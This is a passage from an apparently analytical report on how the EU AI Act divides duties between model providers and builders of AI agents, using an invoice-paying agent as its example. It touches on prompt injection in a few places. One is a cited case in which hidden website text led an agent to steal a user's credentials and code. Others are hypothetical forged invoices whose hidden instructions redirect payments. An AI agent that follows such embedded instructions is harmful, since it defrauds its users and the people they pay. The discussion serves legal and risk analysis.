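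The European Commission says the high threshold supports innovation because it lets the vast majority of developers build on existing models "without excessive regulatory burden". It acknowledges that few modifications currently meet the criterion, but calls the threshold forward-looking because modifiers may use more compute in future. The innovation argument is convincing for a firm that tunes a model on its own invoices, but weaker for agents, because their builders can add a great deal of capability without any training. The Commission has said that its approach may change with technology and the market.

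Scaffolding can also create new duties under the rules for AI systems, where compute is irrelevant. According to CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a company that modifies a system in a way that makes it high-risk may become the provider of the modified system. For example, the accountancy practice that bought the invoice agent might become a provider if it adapted the agent to screen job applicants, even if it only wrote a new prompt and connected the agent to the recruitment inbox. CERRE adds that an agent's intended purpose and risk class can be harder to discern than those of other systems.

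### Models that their developers keep out of the EU

A builder can also become a model provider without changing the model. Suppose a developer supplies its model only outside the EU, and the invoice firm obtains it there and builds it into an agent that it sells in the EU. Under the GPAI Guidelines, the model counts as placed on the EU market along with the agent. The developer is normally the model's provider, even if it never sought European customers.

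However, a builder becomes the model's provider if it brings the model into the EU even though the developer has excluded distribution and use there "in a clear and unequivocal way", for example in a licence clause. The exclusion must also cover the model's integration into systems meant for the EU market.

The Guidelines do not limit this builder's duties to its own modifications, and it may not have made any. It would presumably have to meet all the obligations in Article 53 for the whole model, and all those in Article 55 if the model carries systemic risk. These include providing technical documentation of the training process and a summary of the training data, even though the builder had access to neither. Few agent builders could do this without the developer's help, and a developer that has excluded the EU has little reason to help. Most firms therefore have a reason to choose another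 model.

The Commission wants every general-purpose model used in the EU to comply with the Act. Without a rule that can pass a model provider's duties to builders, a developer could prohibit use of its model in the EU while its customers used it there anyway, and no one would be responsible for the model's compliance. But the rule leads to very different treatment of builders. If a developer allows EU use, a builder that retrains the model with 2.5% of its original compute has no model provider duties under the indicator, while a builder that uses a model excluded from the EU may have all of them, even if it doesn't change the model.

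### Agents built on open-weight models

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. If the model's developer has not excluded the EU market, a builder that runs an agent on the unmodified model remains the provider of a system only, like a builder that buys API access. If the builder fine-tunes the model, it controls the weights and can hardly argue that the original developer modified them.

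The threshold is also easier to reach with small models. A model with 3 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens took about 1.8 × 10^23 FLOP, so the threshold is a third of that, 6 × 10^22 FLOP. At the chip speed and utilisation that the European Commission assumes in its calculations, a hundred Nvidia H100 chips would reach that in two weeks. Ten thousand of them would need more than six weeks to reach the threshold for the frontier model in the earlier example. If the developer has published the number of parameters and training tokens, the builder can use them to estimate the original compute and does not need the fallback.

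A company that modifies a model enough to become its provider may have to do more paperwork than the original developer did. The exemption for free and open-source models covers a modified version only if the company releases that version on the same open terms. If it keeps the tuned weights private and sells access to the agent, it must document its changes. In both cases, it must have a copyright policy and provide a training summary.

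Builders should therefore read the licence before they download the weights. The Commission treats a licence as free and open-source only if it lets anyone use the model, subject to narrow restrictions, so a licence that excludes the whole EU would almost certainly not qualify. A builder that ignored that exclusion would become the model's provider and couldn't rely on the open-source exemption.

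## What must a model provider tell those who build agents on its model?

A model provider must give agent builders enough information to understand what its model can and cannot do and to meet their own duties under the AI Act. At a minimum, it must give them the eleven items in Annex XII. Those items explain fairly well how to connect a model to other software, but contain almost nothing about how reliably it works once connected. A builder who wants error rates or advance notice of model changes has to rely on the general duty to provide enough information, and may have to argue about what that duty covers.

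Both requirements are in Article 53(1)(b). The text on the European Commission's *Article 53* page, as amended in July 2026, joins them with "and", so a provider can complete every item in the Annex and still breach the general duty. The provider must give the information to companies that "intend to integrate" the model, so the invoice firm can ask for it before buying access.

The general duty is meant to help builders understand a model and comply with the law, but for most agents only the first purpose matters. The European Commission's *Recital 101* page says that builders need a good understanding of a model both to integrate it into their products and to fulfil their obligations "under this or other regulations". Article 53 mentions only obligations under the AI Act. The invoice firm has few of those, so it will have a stronger case if it argues that it needs to understand the model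 than if it argues that it needs help with compliance. A firm whose agent screens job applicants could make both arguments.

### The eleven items in Annex XII

The European Commission's *Annex XII* page includes several routine requirements. The provider must state the model's release date, methods of distribution, licence, architecture and number of parameters, and the type, origin and curation of its training data. It must also share its acceptable use policy, whose content is left to the contract between the two companies.

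The item most relevant to agents is how the model "interacts, or can be used to interact" with outside hardware or software. For the invoice agent's model, a full answer would describe the format of a tool call, how many tools the model can handle at once, whether it can issue several calls in one reply and how it responds when a tool returns an error. The words "can be used to interact" seem to cover even a model that only produces text and leaves the interacting to the customer's software.

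The list of information for authorities has no matching item. That list, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 11 Technical Documentation Referred to in Article 53(1), Point (a)*, also omits the versions of software relevant to using the model, which builders do get. For an agent, this could mean the version of the API or of the library that formats tool calls. An update to either can break an agent even if the model stays the same.

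The provider must also describe the technical means of integrating the model, such as instructions for use, infrastructure and tools. This item overlaps with the one on interaction, but it focuses on what the builder needs to connect the model rather than on what the model can do with the things connected to it. The provider must separately state the maximum size of inputs and outputs. The Annex's example is the context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. An agent's input grows with every tool result, so it may reach this limit long before a chatbot's would.

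Finally, the provider must state the tasks it intends the model to perform and the types of AI system builders can integrate it into. This is the obvious place to say whether the model suits an agent that acts without approval. None of the eleven items mentions limitations, test results or errors. The word "limitations" appears only in the general duty.

### What the Code adds

Measure 1.1 of the Transparency Chapter in the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Oliver and Bommasani, 2025) requires a signatory to have its documentation ready when it places a model on the market. The signatory must update the documentation when relevant facts change, including for new versions of the same model, and keep old versions of the documentation until ten years after the model's release. Measure 1.3 requires it to check the quality of the documentation and protect it from unintended alteration.

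Builders will use Measure 1.2 of the Transparency Chapter, which requires signatories to publish contact details for requests and give builders the latest version of the information meant for them. If a builder asks for more, the signatory must supply whatever the builder needs to understand the model well and comply with the Act. It must answer within a reasonable time, and within 14 days at most unless there are exceptional circumstances, which the Chapter does not define. The 14-day limit does not bind providers that have not signed the Chapter, such as Meta and xAI.

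According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, providers must proactively make the standard documentation available to builders. Builders should need the contact address only to request other information.

The *Model Documentation Form* has ticks beside each field to show who may see it. Signatories may use the form or a layout of their own. Authorities receive their fields only when the AI Office requests them, and national authorities have to go through that office. Each request must state its legal basis and purpose and cover only what is strictly necessary.

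| Information | Who may see it |
|---|---|
| Input and output types; architecture; release date; acceptable use policy; intended uses; suitable systems | Builders and authorities |
| Technical means of integration; required hardware and software | Builders only |
| Number of parameters | Exact figure for the AI Office; a range for builders and national authorities |
| Type, origin and curation of training data | Builders and authorities |
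| Languages, regions and subjects that the training data covers; measures against bias | Authorities only |
| Training method, training compute and energy use | Authorities only |

Some of these choices cause problems for builders. From the Form, a firm in Slovakia can learn how the provider cleaned its training data, but not whether the data contained much Slovak. The builder of a recruitment agent doesn't see what the provider did about bias in the data. A builder that plans to fine-tune the model doesn't see the training compute, although the one-third indicator depends on it. The builder can't estimate the figure from the Form either, because it gets only a range for the number of parameters and no count of the training tokens. It could ask for the figure in order to comply with the Act, but the provider would probably reply that the figure is a trade secret.

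Evaluation results are the largest omission. Article 53(1)(a) requires every model provider to record them for the authorities. For models with systemic risk, Annex XI also requires the metrics used and the method for identifying limitations, and signatories cover both in the Model Report. The AI Office can therefore study a frontier model's limitations in some detail, but the form given to a company connecting that model to a bank account has no field for them.

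Authorities may even know more about the model inside an agent than the agent's builder does. If the invoice firm extended its agent to judge people's creditworthiness, the agent would be a high-risk system, and a national authority examining it could obtain, through the AI Office, documentation on the model that the firm had never seen.

### The Form for the invoice agent's model

*AI Agents Under EU Law* describes common types of agent, including a finance agent much like the invoice firm's. This agent extracts data from PDFs, checks them against purchase orders, routes them for approval and triggers payment, with connections to accounting software and banking APIs. The entries below are invented, but a provider selling such a firm access to a large model could plausibly write them.

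| Field | Possible entry | What the firm learns |
|---|---|---|
| Input types and maximum size | Text and images; 200,000 tokens in total | It can send scanned invoices, but not an unlimited number in one run |
| Output types and maximum size | Text; 16,000 tokens | A tool call will fit easily |
| Intended uses | Data analysis, programming, document processing | Reading invoices is an expected use |
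| Suitable types of system | Assistants, decision support, and autonomous systems in which a person approves consequential actions | Paying without approval goes beyond what the provider recommends |
| Technical means of integration | API; the customer describes each tool and its data fields, runs the calls and returns the results | How to connect the order lookup and the bank |
| Required hardware | Not applicable | Nothing |
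| Required software | Client library, version 4 or later | Which library to install |
| Acceptable use policy | Link | Where to find the rules on use |

The firm can use the size limit to plan its agent's runs. Suppose each invoice, with its order record and tool results, adds 2,500 tokens to the input. If the firm's program never clears old material, the input reaches the 200,000-token limit after eighty invoices, or slightly sooner once the instructions and tool descriptions are counted. The firm can tell from this that it should start a fresh run for each invoice or small batch, but not whether the model starts to confuse suppliers at 50,000 tokens.

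The provider could also have written much less. The Form lets it list either the types of system that are suitable or the types that aren't, so it could have excluded surveillance without mentioning agents. It has the same choice for intended uses. The recommended lengths for the fields that builders see add up to only 1,120 words, including 100 for the technical means of integration. The Annex's item on interaction with outside software has no field of its own, and the nearest fields cover only what a builder requires to integrate or use the model. A provider could have completed such a field with "standard API with tool calling" and told the firm almost nothing about how the model uses tools.

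The Open Data Institute (ODI), a British non-profit that commented on three drafts of the Chapter, objects to the Form's open text boxes for this reason. The ODI's *Can the EU Code of Practice improve AI transparency* argues that the boxes allow sparse answers, and proposes specific criteria and machine-readable documentation. Its example is the description of training data, but the objection applies at least as well to the fields on integration, where a builder needs exact details.

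### What an agent builder would still want to know

The invoice firm would first want to know how often the model gets a tool call wrong, for instance by choosing the wrong tool or copying an account number incorrectly. Small differences matter because an agent makes many calls. If each call is correct 99% of the time, errors are independent and nothing catches them, the chance of getting through twenty calls without an error is

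0.99^20 ≈ 82%

If each call is correct 99.9% of the time, about 98% of runs contain no mistake. Over a thousand invoices, about 20 runs would contain a mistake, compared with roughly 180 at 99% per call. Real errors aren't independent, and a good control loop will catch some of them, but the firm needs at least a rough error rate to decide how many payments a person should check.

An agent builder would also want to know how well the model resists instructions hidden in documents. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) cites a case in which hidden text on a website led Google's Antigravity agent to steal a user's credentials and code. A useful disclosure would give the share of attacks that succeeded in the provider's tests, how many attempts the attacker had, and whether the text arrived in a document, an email or a tool result. The number of attempts matters because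 a fraudster whose first invoice fails to fool the agent can send another.

Behaviour over long tasks is harder to describe. Gardhouse and colleagues recount how Anthropic had its model Claude run an office vending machine for a month. Claude found suitable products and adjusted its stock, but it sold metal cubes below cost, gave discounts to employees who pushed for them and finished the month at a loss. A later version did much better in Anthropic's offices, then lost more than $1,000 at the Wall Street Journal and gave away a games console. An invoice agent could likewise handle single invoices well but give in to a supplier who keeps emailing. The experiment also suggests a limit to what providers can disclose, because the same system performed very differently in two offices.

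Finally, the firm would want notice before the provider changes the model. A new version may perform better on average but fill in the bank's date field differently. The firm needs time to rerun its tests, and ideally a period when it can call both versions. The Form records the model's name, versions and release date, but has no field for how long a version will remain available or how much notice customers will get.

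### Does the general duty fill these gaps?

A provider should tell builders about known weaknesses that affect agents. If a model often miscopies account numbers or follows instructions it finds in documents, that is a limitation in the ordinary sense of the word, and the Safety and Security Chapter lists tool use as a model capability. Signatories also accept, in a recital to the Transparency Chapter, that they may need to take account of technological developments so that the information they provide continues to serve its purpose. Concealing a serious weakness in tool use would be hard to reconcile with that purpose, even if the provider told builders about image formats.

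Gardhouse and colleagues are more doubtful. They accept that the duty could in principle require providers to disclose an agent's uneven abilities, but consider it underspecified. A provider could report that its model performs well on a broad range of tasks, add a few general caveats and claim to have complied, and the Act gives builders few ways to demand more. This criticism of Article 53 is fair, but it applies less to signatories, who must answer specific requests within 14 days. Since 31 July 2026, builders have also been able to complain formally through the channel described in the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026).

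Under Measure 1.2, a signatory must supply additional information "insofar as" this is necessary for a good understanding of the model "and" for the builder's compliance with the Act. The better reading is that either purpose is enough. A reluctant signatory could argue that a request must serve both, but the invoice firm would then get very little, because it has so few duties to comply with. Article 53 sets out two things that the information must achieve, and a code meant to help providers comply with the Article can't sensibly remove one of them for most builders.

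Article 25(2), as amended in July 2026, is clearer than Article 53. It requires the original provider of an AI system to help a company that turns it into a high-risk system. According to Gardhouse and colleagues, this includes disclosing "known limitations and failure modes" and giving targeted technical access for testing, unless the original provider has clearly specified that nobody should adapt the system in this way. Since lawmakers left Article 53 as it was, a model provider could argue that it requires less. That argument is stronger against a right to technical access than against a right to be told about failures, because a known failure mode is surely a kind of limitation.

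Whether a provider must run new tests for a builder is less clear. The Article requires it to "draw up" information that enables a good understanding of the model, so not knowing the model's basic limitations is no excuse. But an error rate depends partly on how the builder names and describes its tools, and the provider has never seen the invoice firm's tools. Gardhouse and colleagues note that model providers cannot fully anticipate risks that arise only in a particular agent, tool configuration and setting. The most defensible position is that the provider must share relevant results it already has and describe how it obtained them, and that the firm must test its own agent. The firm would then get most of what it wants to know about tool calls and hidden instructions, but less about long tasks, where results from one setting may not carry over to another.

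Trade secrets complicate this further, because the whole of Article 53(1)(b) is subject to their protection. A provider may reasonably refuse to share the attack prompts from its security tests, because they would help fraudsters as well as builders. It would find it harder to justify withholding the attacks' overall success rate. Oliver and Bommasani note that anyone who receives information from the Form must keep it confidential, so a provider can't assume that what it tells a customer will reach its competitors.

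The duty to inform is weakest on advance notice. Providers must keep their documentation up to date, and signatories to the Code of Practice must update it for new versions, but a provider can meet both requirements by releasing the new documentation on the same day as the new model. A firm building agents on the model could argue that it can't have a good understanding of a model that changed overnight. That argument supports telling the firm about the change but gives little support for telling it a month earlier, so a firm that wants advance notice needs a term in its contract.

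Builders of high-risk agents will be in a better position from December 2027, when the rules for most such agents begin to apply. Article 15 will require these builders to design for accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and to declare accuracy levels in the instructions for use. The builder of a recruitment agent can then tell the provider exactly which duty it can't meet without the provider's figures. Any builder will do better to name its tools, the documents its agent reads and the test results it wants than to ask generally for "limitations".

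### The exemption for open-source models

Providers of free and open-source models do not have to give builders this documentation, unless the model carries systemic risk. To qualify for this exemption under Article 53(2), a provider must release the model under a licence that allows anyone to access, use, modify and distribute it, and must publish the weights and information on the model's architecture and usage. Under the European Commission's GPAI Guidelines, a provider loses the exemption if its licence forbids commercial use or requires separate permission above a certain number of users, or if it offers the model only on its own paid platform.

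The exemption still leaves agent builders with some information and control. According to the Guidelines, the published information on usage must cover at least the model's input and output types, its capabilities and limitations, and the technical means of integration. An exempt provider therefore has to publish something about limitations, while a signatory with a closed model can complete its Form without mentioning them. A builder that downloads the weights can also test them as it likes, and nobody can replace its model without warning. But the builder no longer has anyone who is obliged to answer its questions.

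The exemption for open models does not cover those with systemic risk, so a firm that runs one of the strongest open models on its own servers has the same right to information as a firm that pays for API access.

### What providers publish

Neither the Act nor the Code requires providers to publish what they tell builders, although the Code encourages them to consider doing so. Some have published it. The ODI reports that Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, published transparency reports in the EU's format soon after the Code appeared. Most comparisons between providers rely on public information, so they may miss what customers receive privately.

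The broadest comparison is an annual index of how transparent model developers are about their work. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators covering how they build a model, the model itself and its use. The researchers asked companies to submit reports and collected the information themselves for the six that didn't. The average score was about 41 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024. The researchers had changed the indicators and added companies such as Alibaba and xAI, so the averages aren't strictly comparable, but most of the companies scored in both years also did worse.

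Scores varied very widely between providers. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while Anthropic and OpenAI were in a middle group of seven that averaged 36. Anthropic disclosed everything OpenAI did except a bug bounty and a policy on retaining and deleting data, and it also disclosed things OpenAI did not. Companies that sell mainly to other businesses were consistently more open than the rest, which is mildly encouraging for agent builders. Open weights were a poor guide to how much a company disclosed. Among companies that release them, IBM and AI21 Labs averaged 81, but DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, whose open models are more influential, averaged 30.

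Wan and colleagues found that companies that had signed the Code scored only slightly higher than others, mostly because they disclosed more about matters such as usage policies. Mistral AI signed the Code but was in the bottom group, which averaged 15. The index is an imperfect measure of compliance with Article 53(1)(b), since much of it covers training data, computing power and other matters that builders have no right to see. Its findings on evaluations are more relevant. Companies usually published test results, but often with too little detail for outsiders to reproduce them. The invoice firm can't learn much from a score for tool use if it doesn't know which tools the test included or how many attempts the model had.

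Finished agents come with even less safety information. In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) examined 30 widely used agents, nearly all of which ran on OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini models. They recorded 45 facts about each agent from public sources, without testing the agents, and gave the developers four weeks to correct the entries. They found no public information for 135 of 240 safety-related entries, and only four agents had been evaluated for safety separately from their underlying models. They left out features of those models, so their figures don't show what model providers tell builders. The figures do suggest that a firm choosing between ready-made agents will often find no safety tests of the product itself.

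Both indices describe 2025, before the AI Office could fine model providers, so they can't show whether enforcement has helped. Providers also publish useful information that no form requires. A builder can learn more about long tasks from the vending-machine losses Anthropic reported than from a completed Model Documentation Form. But Anthropic ran those experiments and published the results voluntarily, and Article 53 doesn't clearly oblige it to do either for its next model.

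## What do usage policies and API terms settle between model providers and agent builders?

Usage policies and API terms make the agent builder responsible for what its agent does and for nearly all the cost when the agent goes wrong. They also settle which uses need a person's approval, what the provider may monitor and how quickly it can cut off access. They can't release either company from its duties under the AI Act.

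When the invoice firm buys API access, it accepts commercial terms on matters such as liability and termination, which also bind it to the provider's acceptable use policy. A firm that downloads an open-weight model instead gets a licence to use the weights on stated conditions.

The Act gives legal effect to some of the wording in these policies and terms. Whether an AI system is high-risk depends largely on its intended purpose, which Article 3(12) defines as the use the provider specifies in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation. Under Article 25(2), a system's original provider need not help another company turn it into a high-risk system if the provider has clearly ruled out that change. Both provisions apply to systems, while model providers must include their acceptable use policy in the information required by Annex XII and must meet the duties in Article 53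 whatever the policy forbids.

### Who answers for the agent's actions

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* requires users to ensure that the agents they build comply with it, including when those agents act through tools, browsers or connected systems. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms, dates the current policy to 12 November 2026 in its *Anthropic API Usage Policy*. The May 2025 version of OpenAI's Services Agreement makes the customer solely responsible for all use of the model's outputs.

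Google's terms have expanded to cover actions as well as content. Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (May 2024) made developers responsible for how they used generated content. A newer version also makes them solely responsible for actions and tasks, according to the machine-written summary in ConductAtlas' *Gemini API Terms of Service*. Google's *Gemini Business Additional Terms of Service*, which cover a workplace product rather than the API, make the customer responsible for supervising its agents and for "all actions they perform".

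Open licences put the risk on the user. Mistral AI, for instance, has released several models under Apache 2.0, a 2004 software licence that disclaims warranties and liability and restricts no particular use. Other open-weight models come with restrictions on use. Google's *Health AI Developer Foundations Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) covers Google's downloadable health models and any model derived from them, so a builder that fine-tunes one is still bound by the restrictions.

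| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Apache 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human approval | Before advice or decisions about individuals in eleven areas | Before high-stakes actions in sensitive areas | Supervision of automated decisions that harm individual rights in high-risk domains | Not required |
| Monitoring | Yes, with longer data retention for some models | Yes | Yes, by software and people | None |
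| Claims the builder must cover | Those about its inputs or prohibited uses | Those about its applications | Those about its data or applications | Those arising from any warranty it offers |
| Loss of access | Suspension for suspected breach; 30 days' notice to end the contract | Suspension for breach; notice if an update materially reduces functionality | Suspension if a breach continues for 24 hours | Copyright licence is irrevocable |

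The Google entries on claims and loss of access come from ConductAtlas' *Google Cloud Terms*, another machine-written summary, so builders should check them against the contract they sign.

### When a person must approve

Anthropic requires human review in eleven areas, including credit, insurance, housing and employment. A person with suitable training or experience and the authority to change the model's recommendation must review it before the builder delivers it as advice or acts on it. The builder must also tell the individual concerned that it used AI.

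None of the eleven areas covers paying suppliers. The finance area covers investment recommendations and personal tax, and Anthropic expressly excludes business operations that don't advise or decide about a specific individual. Under this policy, the invoice firm can therefore let its agent pay without approval. In August 2025, Anthropic's *Usage Policy Update* limited the requirements to consumer-facing outputs and exempted dealings between businesses. The current policy has no such exemption, so a company that sells a recruitment agent to employers now has to arrange for human review.

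The rule in OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, is harder to apply to invoices. It forbids customers to automate "high-stakes actions in sensitive areas without human review", which include transactions that materially affect a person's consequential interests in areas such as "financial activities and credit". Paying a large wholesaler late would hardly qualify, but failing to pay a freelance translator who depends on the money might. The firm would be prudent to require human approval for large payments and for any payment to a new bank account, which would also help protect it against fraud.

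Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* also lists finance as a high-risk domain, but requires human supervision only where an automated decision has a "material detrimental impact on individual rights". Most supplier payments have far less impact than that.

These areas overlap heavily with the high-risk categories in Annex III of the Act, and the providers allow most of them under conditions instead of banning them. A builder can use any of the three companies' models to screen job applicants if a person supervises the decisions. Anthropic prohibits using its models to make or suggest decisions in law enforcement and criminal justice, while OpenAI requires its approval for law enforcement uses. Both prohibit inferring employees' emotions except for medical or safety reasons, as the Act already does.

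The contracts already require more human oversight than the law does. Article 14 of the Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them, but this applies to recruitment systems only from December 2027. Anthropic's policy also requires a person to approve each decision, which Article 14 generally does not. A builder that meets only the Act's standard could still lose access to its model.

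Anthropic has stricter rules for agents that control dangerous equipment. Limits such as those on speed or temperature must be built into the equipment or a controller independent of the model's output, and a qualified person must be able to stop the machine at any time. The invoice firm's software cap on payments follows the same principle, though Anthropic doesn't require such a cap.

### What the provider may monitor, change or withdraw

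All three companies look for misuse. Google's enforcement page for its *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* describes using both automated systems and human review. OpenAI's agreement allows it to use customer content to enforce its policies and prevent abuse, and Anthropic can require customers to answer reasonable questions about how they use its models. These clauses make it easier for signatories of the Code to carry out their own monitoring duties.

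A builder can't always negotiate its way out of data retention. Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* let the company designate "Covered Models", whose inputs and outputs it can keep and review for safety even if it has promised a customer not to retain data. The invoice firm's inputs include suppliers' names and bank details, so it should find out whether its model is a Covered Model before it tells suppliers how long anyone keeps their data.

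Builders depend on their contracts for advance notice of model changes, because Article 53 gives them little help, and the standard terms give them little more. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* allow the company to end the contract with 30 days' notice, but don't set a notice period for replacing one model with another. ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Commercial Terms* dates these terms to June 2025 and reports that they were still in place in October 2026.

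OpenAI promises to email customers if an update "materially reduces" what the service can do. A customer then has five business days to decide whether to leave, and must give 30 days' notice if it leaves. According to ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Business Terms*, the version dated 1 January 2026 keeps these terms. They don't require OpenAI to send the email before the change. They also may not cover a small change in how the model formats tool calls, which could break the invoice firm's payments without obviously reducing what the service can do.

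Agent features in beta carry more risk for builders. Anthropic provides no indemnity for beta services and limits its liability to the customer's fees for the past year or $1,000, whichever is less. OpenAI accepts no liability for its beta services and may change them at any time without notice.

### The fraudulent bill

Suppose a fraudster sends the firm an invoice that copies a real supplier's layout but gives a different account number. The agent pays €20,000 into that account, and the firm still owes the real supplier. The firm has spent €1,500 on API access in the past year.

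If the model came from Anthropic, the firm would first have to show that Anthropic had broken the contract. This would be difficult because Anthropic supplies outputs "as is", doesn't warrant that they are accurate and leaves the customer to decide where human review is appropriate. Even if the firm won, the contract would limit its damages to the fees it had paid in the previous 12 months, so it could recover at most €1,500, or 7.5% of its loss. Anthropic's indemnity wouldn't help, because it covers only claims by third parties that the service or its outputs infringe their intellectual property. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) offer API customers the same kind of indemnity.

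OpenAI's agreement has a similar cap, but the May 2025 version helps the firm in two ways. The cap doesn't apply to gross negligence, and OpenAI warrants that its services will conform in all material respects with their documentation. If the documentation stated that the model ignores instructions hidden in files, and hidden text in the forged invoice had redirected the payment, the firm could argue that OpenAI breached the warranty. The cap would still apply unless the firm could prove gross negligence. The warranty also gives the provider a reason to write cautious documentation, when builders need it to be specific.

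Builders face greater liability from third-party claims. If the unpaid supplier sued OpenAI, which is unlikely, the firm would have to cover OpenAI's costs and any damages because the claim would relate to the firm's application. Anthropic's customers must cover claims related to their inputs, which here include the forged invoice. The provider's liability for a faulty model is capped at a year's fees, but neither company's cap applies to indemnities, so the builder's liability for claims about its agent has no contractual limit.

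The firm would be worse off if it had sold the agent to the accountancy practice. The practice could claim its €20,000 from the firm, subject to any limit they had agreed, and the firm could recover no more than €1,500 of that.

The firm could also lose its access because of the fraud. If the hidden text made the agent email fake invoices to the firm's other contacts, the agent would be sending fraudulent material, which Anthropic prohibits. The firm would be a victim, but as the user it would also be responsible for what its agent did through its tools. Anthropic could suspend the account if it reasonably believed there was a breach, and its terms exclude liability for the consequences. I would be surprised if a provider cut off a cooperative victim for long, but even a few days without payments can be expensive.

 

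Leaving the loss with the firm is defensible for an ordinary forged invoice, because the firm gave the agent access to the bank and could have had someone phone the supplier about the new account number. It is harder to defend if the provider knew that its model often followed hidden instructions and told nobody. That could breach Article 53, but national law would determine whether the breach also entitled the firm to damages and whether the liability cap still applied.

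### Written agreements under Article 25(4)

Article 25(4) of the Act requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and a third party that supplies an AI system, tools, services, components or processes for it. The agreement must specify the information, capabilities, technical access and other assistance that the system's provider needs to comply fully with the Act, based on the generally acknowledged state of the art.

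Article 25(4) doesn't list general-purpose models among the things supplied, but it almost certainly covers them. Under Recital 97, models are essential components of AI systems. Article 25(4) also exempts suppliers of free and open-source tools and components "other than general-purpose AI models", an exception that would be pointless if the rule didn't cover models. The rule can operate alongside Article 53 because it adds to what model providers owe all builders under that article when a builder has a high-risk system, though a provider could argue that Article 53 lists everything it owes.

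The builder of a recruitment agent could use such an agreement to obtain error rates for different groups of applicants, access for testing and notice of new model versions. The standard terms described above provide none of this in the form that Article 25(4) requires. Providers still have time, since the rule takes effect with the other high-risk rules. They will probably offer a standard addendum, as they did for data protection, where EU law also requires a written contract. OpenAI's agreement incorporates a data processing addendum (OpenAI, 2025), as does Anthropic's. An addendum that every customer accepts with a click would take little effort, but it would have to be specific enough to help builders of both recruitment and credit-scoring agents.

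The rule fits open-weight models badly. Read literally, the Act requires the model's developer and the builder to come to an agreement even when the model is open-weight. A builder that downloads a model under Apache 2.0 has a written licence, but the licence does not oblige the developer to provide assistance, and the developer may not know that the builder exists.

The AI Office may recommend voluntary model terms for these agreements, and the Commission planned guidelines on responsibilities along the value chain for 2026. As of early December, there is no sign of a final version of either. The invoice firm has no right to an Article 25(4) agreement in any case, because its agent isn't high-risk.

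### What a contract can't change

A model provider and an agent builder can agree by contract which of them pays for a failure, and the contract can entitle the builder to more information than the Act does. But it can't change either company's duties to the authorities. If the invoice firm agreed to take on "all obligations under the AI Act", the model provider would still have to document its model, and the AI Office could still fine the provider for failing to do so. The provider could at most try to recover the fine from the firm.

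Anthropic's terms require each party to comply with the laws that apply to it. The customer's indemnity of Anthropic doesn't cover claims to the extent that they arise from Anthropic's own violations of law. OpenAI's May 2025 agreement has no such exception to the customer's indemnity.

Contracts also don't bind people who never signed them. Under the EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers software placed on the market after 9 December 2026, a manufacturer can't use a contract to exclude its liability to an injured person. The directive protects individuals against harms such as injury and property damage, so it wouldn't help a firm that had paid a fraudster.

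A ban on high-risk use is the hardest case because here the Act lets a company's own wording affect its duties. Suppose a provider sells a general office agent and forbids customers to use it for recruitment, but can see from its monitoring that hundreds of them feed it job applications every day. On a literal reading, the customers become the providers of the recruitment systems under Article 25(1), and the ban still excuses the original provider from helping them. The text does not make this excuse depend on what the original provider knows.

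That reading is less convincing because the intended purpose depends on sales material and instructions as well as terms of use. A ban would achieve little if the company's website advertised faster hiring. Even without that advertising, if a provider sees the breaches, keeps charging those customers and improves the product for them, its conduct is evidence that it intends the banned use. A court could reasonably conclude that the provider had not "clearly specified" that the use was excluded. The ban should protect a provider that enforces it, for example by warning customers and suspending those who persist. It gives much less protection to a provider that finds breaches and does nothing, and monitoring makes it harder for a provider to plead ignorance.

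The ban matters less for a company that supplies only the model. Its duties under Article 53 don't depend on how customers use the model, and if the model carries systemic risk, the company must consider foreseeable misuse even if its policy forbids it. The company could still cite the ban to argue that it never supplied its model for a high-risk system and so doesn't need an agreement under Article 25(4). But Article 25(4) has no exception for such bans, and the argument would be weakest if the company knew about the use and kept supplying the model.

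### Why small builders get standard terms

The best argument for the providers' terms is that providers can't see or control what their customers build. The invoice firm's model provider sees the text of an invoice and the model's request to pay it, but not whether anyone at the firm approves payments, what limits the firm has set at the bank or whether the money reached the right supplier. If the provider had to cover losses like the €20,000 payment for a customer that pays €1,500 a year, it would have to charge far more, inspect every agent or refuse to serve agents that handle money. The builder can reduce the risk of such losses more cheaply than the provider can.

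The argument that providers lack control is less convincing where the provider runs the agent itself. OpenAI designs much of the software around the model in its own agentic features, yet its service terms make customers responsible for the agent's actions, for overseeing it and for transactions it makes on their behalf. Google's terms for agents in Gemini Business are much the same. If lack of control explained who bears the risk, the terms for these products should put noticeably less responsibility on customers than they do.

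Large customers can get better terms. A version of OpenAI's agreement for the US government, approved in April 2026, doesn't require the customer to indemnify OpenAI. It also removes OpenAI's right to suspend the service solely for a breach of its policies, and adds a partial refund if OpenAI discontinues a service. US procurement law, rather than bargaining power, probably explains some of these changes. Even this version caps OpenAI's liability at 12 months' fees, which suggests that a small firm could not get the cap removed.

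In its 2023 amendments to the draft Act, the European Parliament proposed making unfair terms non-binding when suppliers of components for high-risk systems imposed them on small companies and start-ups. The final Act left this rule out. The rule would have given the builder of a recruitment agent some leverage over its supplier, but it would not have helped the invoice firm.

A small builder's main leverage is the ability to switch suppliers, which is easier if its prompts and tool connections don't depend on one company's format. The terms restrict one way of switching, which is to record an agent's successful tool calls and use them to train a small open model to take over the work. OpenAI forbids customers to use outputs to train substitutes for its models, and Anthropic forbids training any AI model on its outputs without permission. These restrictions apply even though the builder may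 own the outputs under both contracts.

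## How do autonomy and tool use count as risk factors?

Autonomy and tool use can help to put a model in the upper tier, and the Code of Practice lists them among the things that providers in that tier must examine. In both cases they are evidence about a model's risks rather than risks in themselves. For example, the invoice agent acts alone and can reach a bank account, but its mistakes will almost never amount to a systemic risk.

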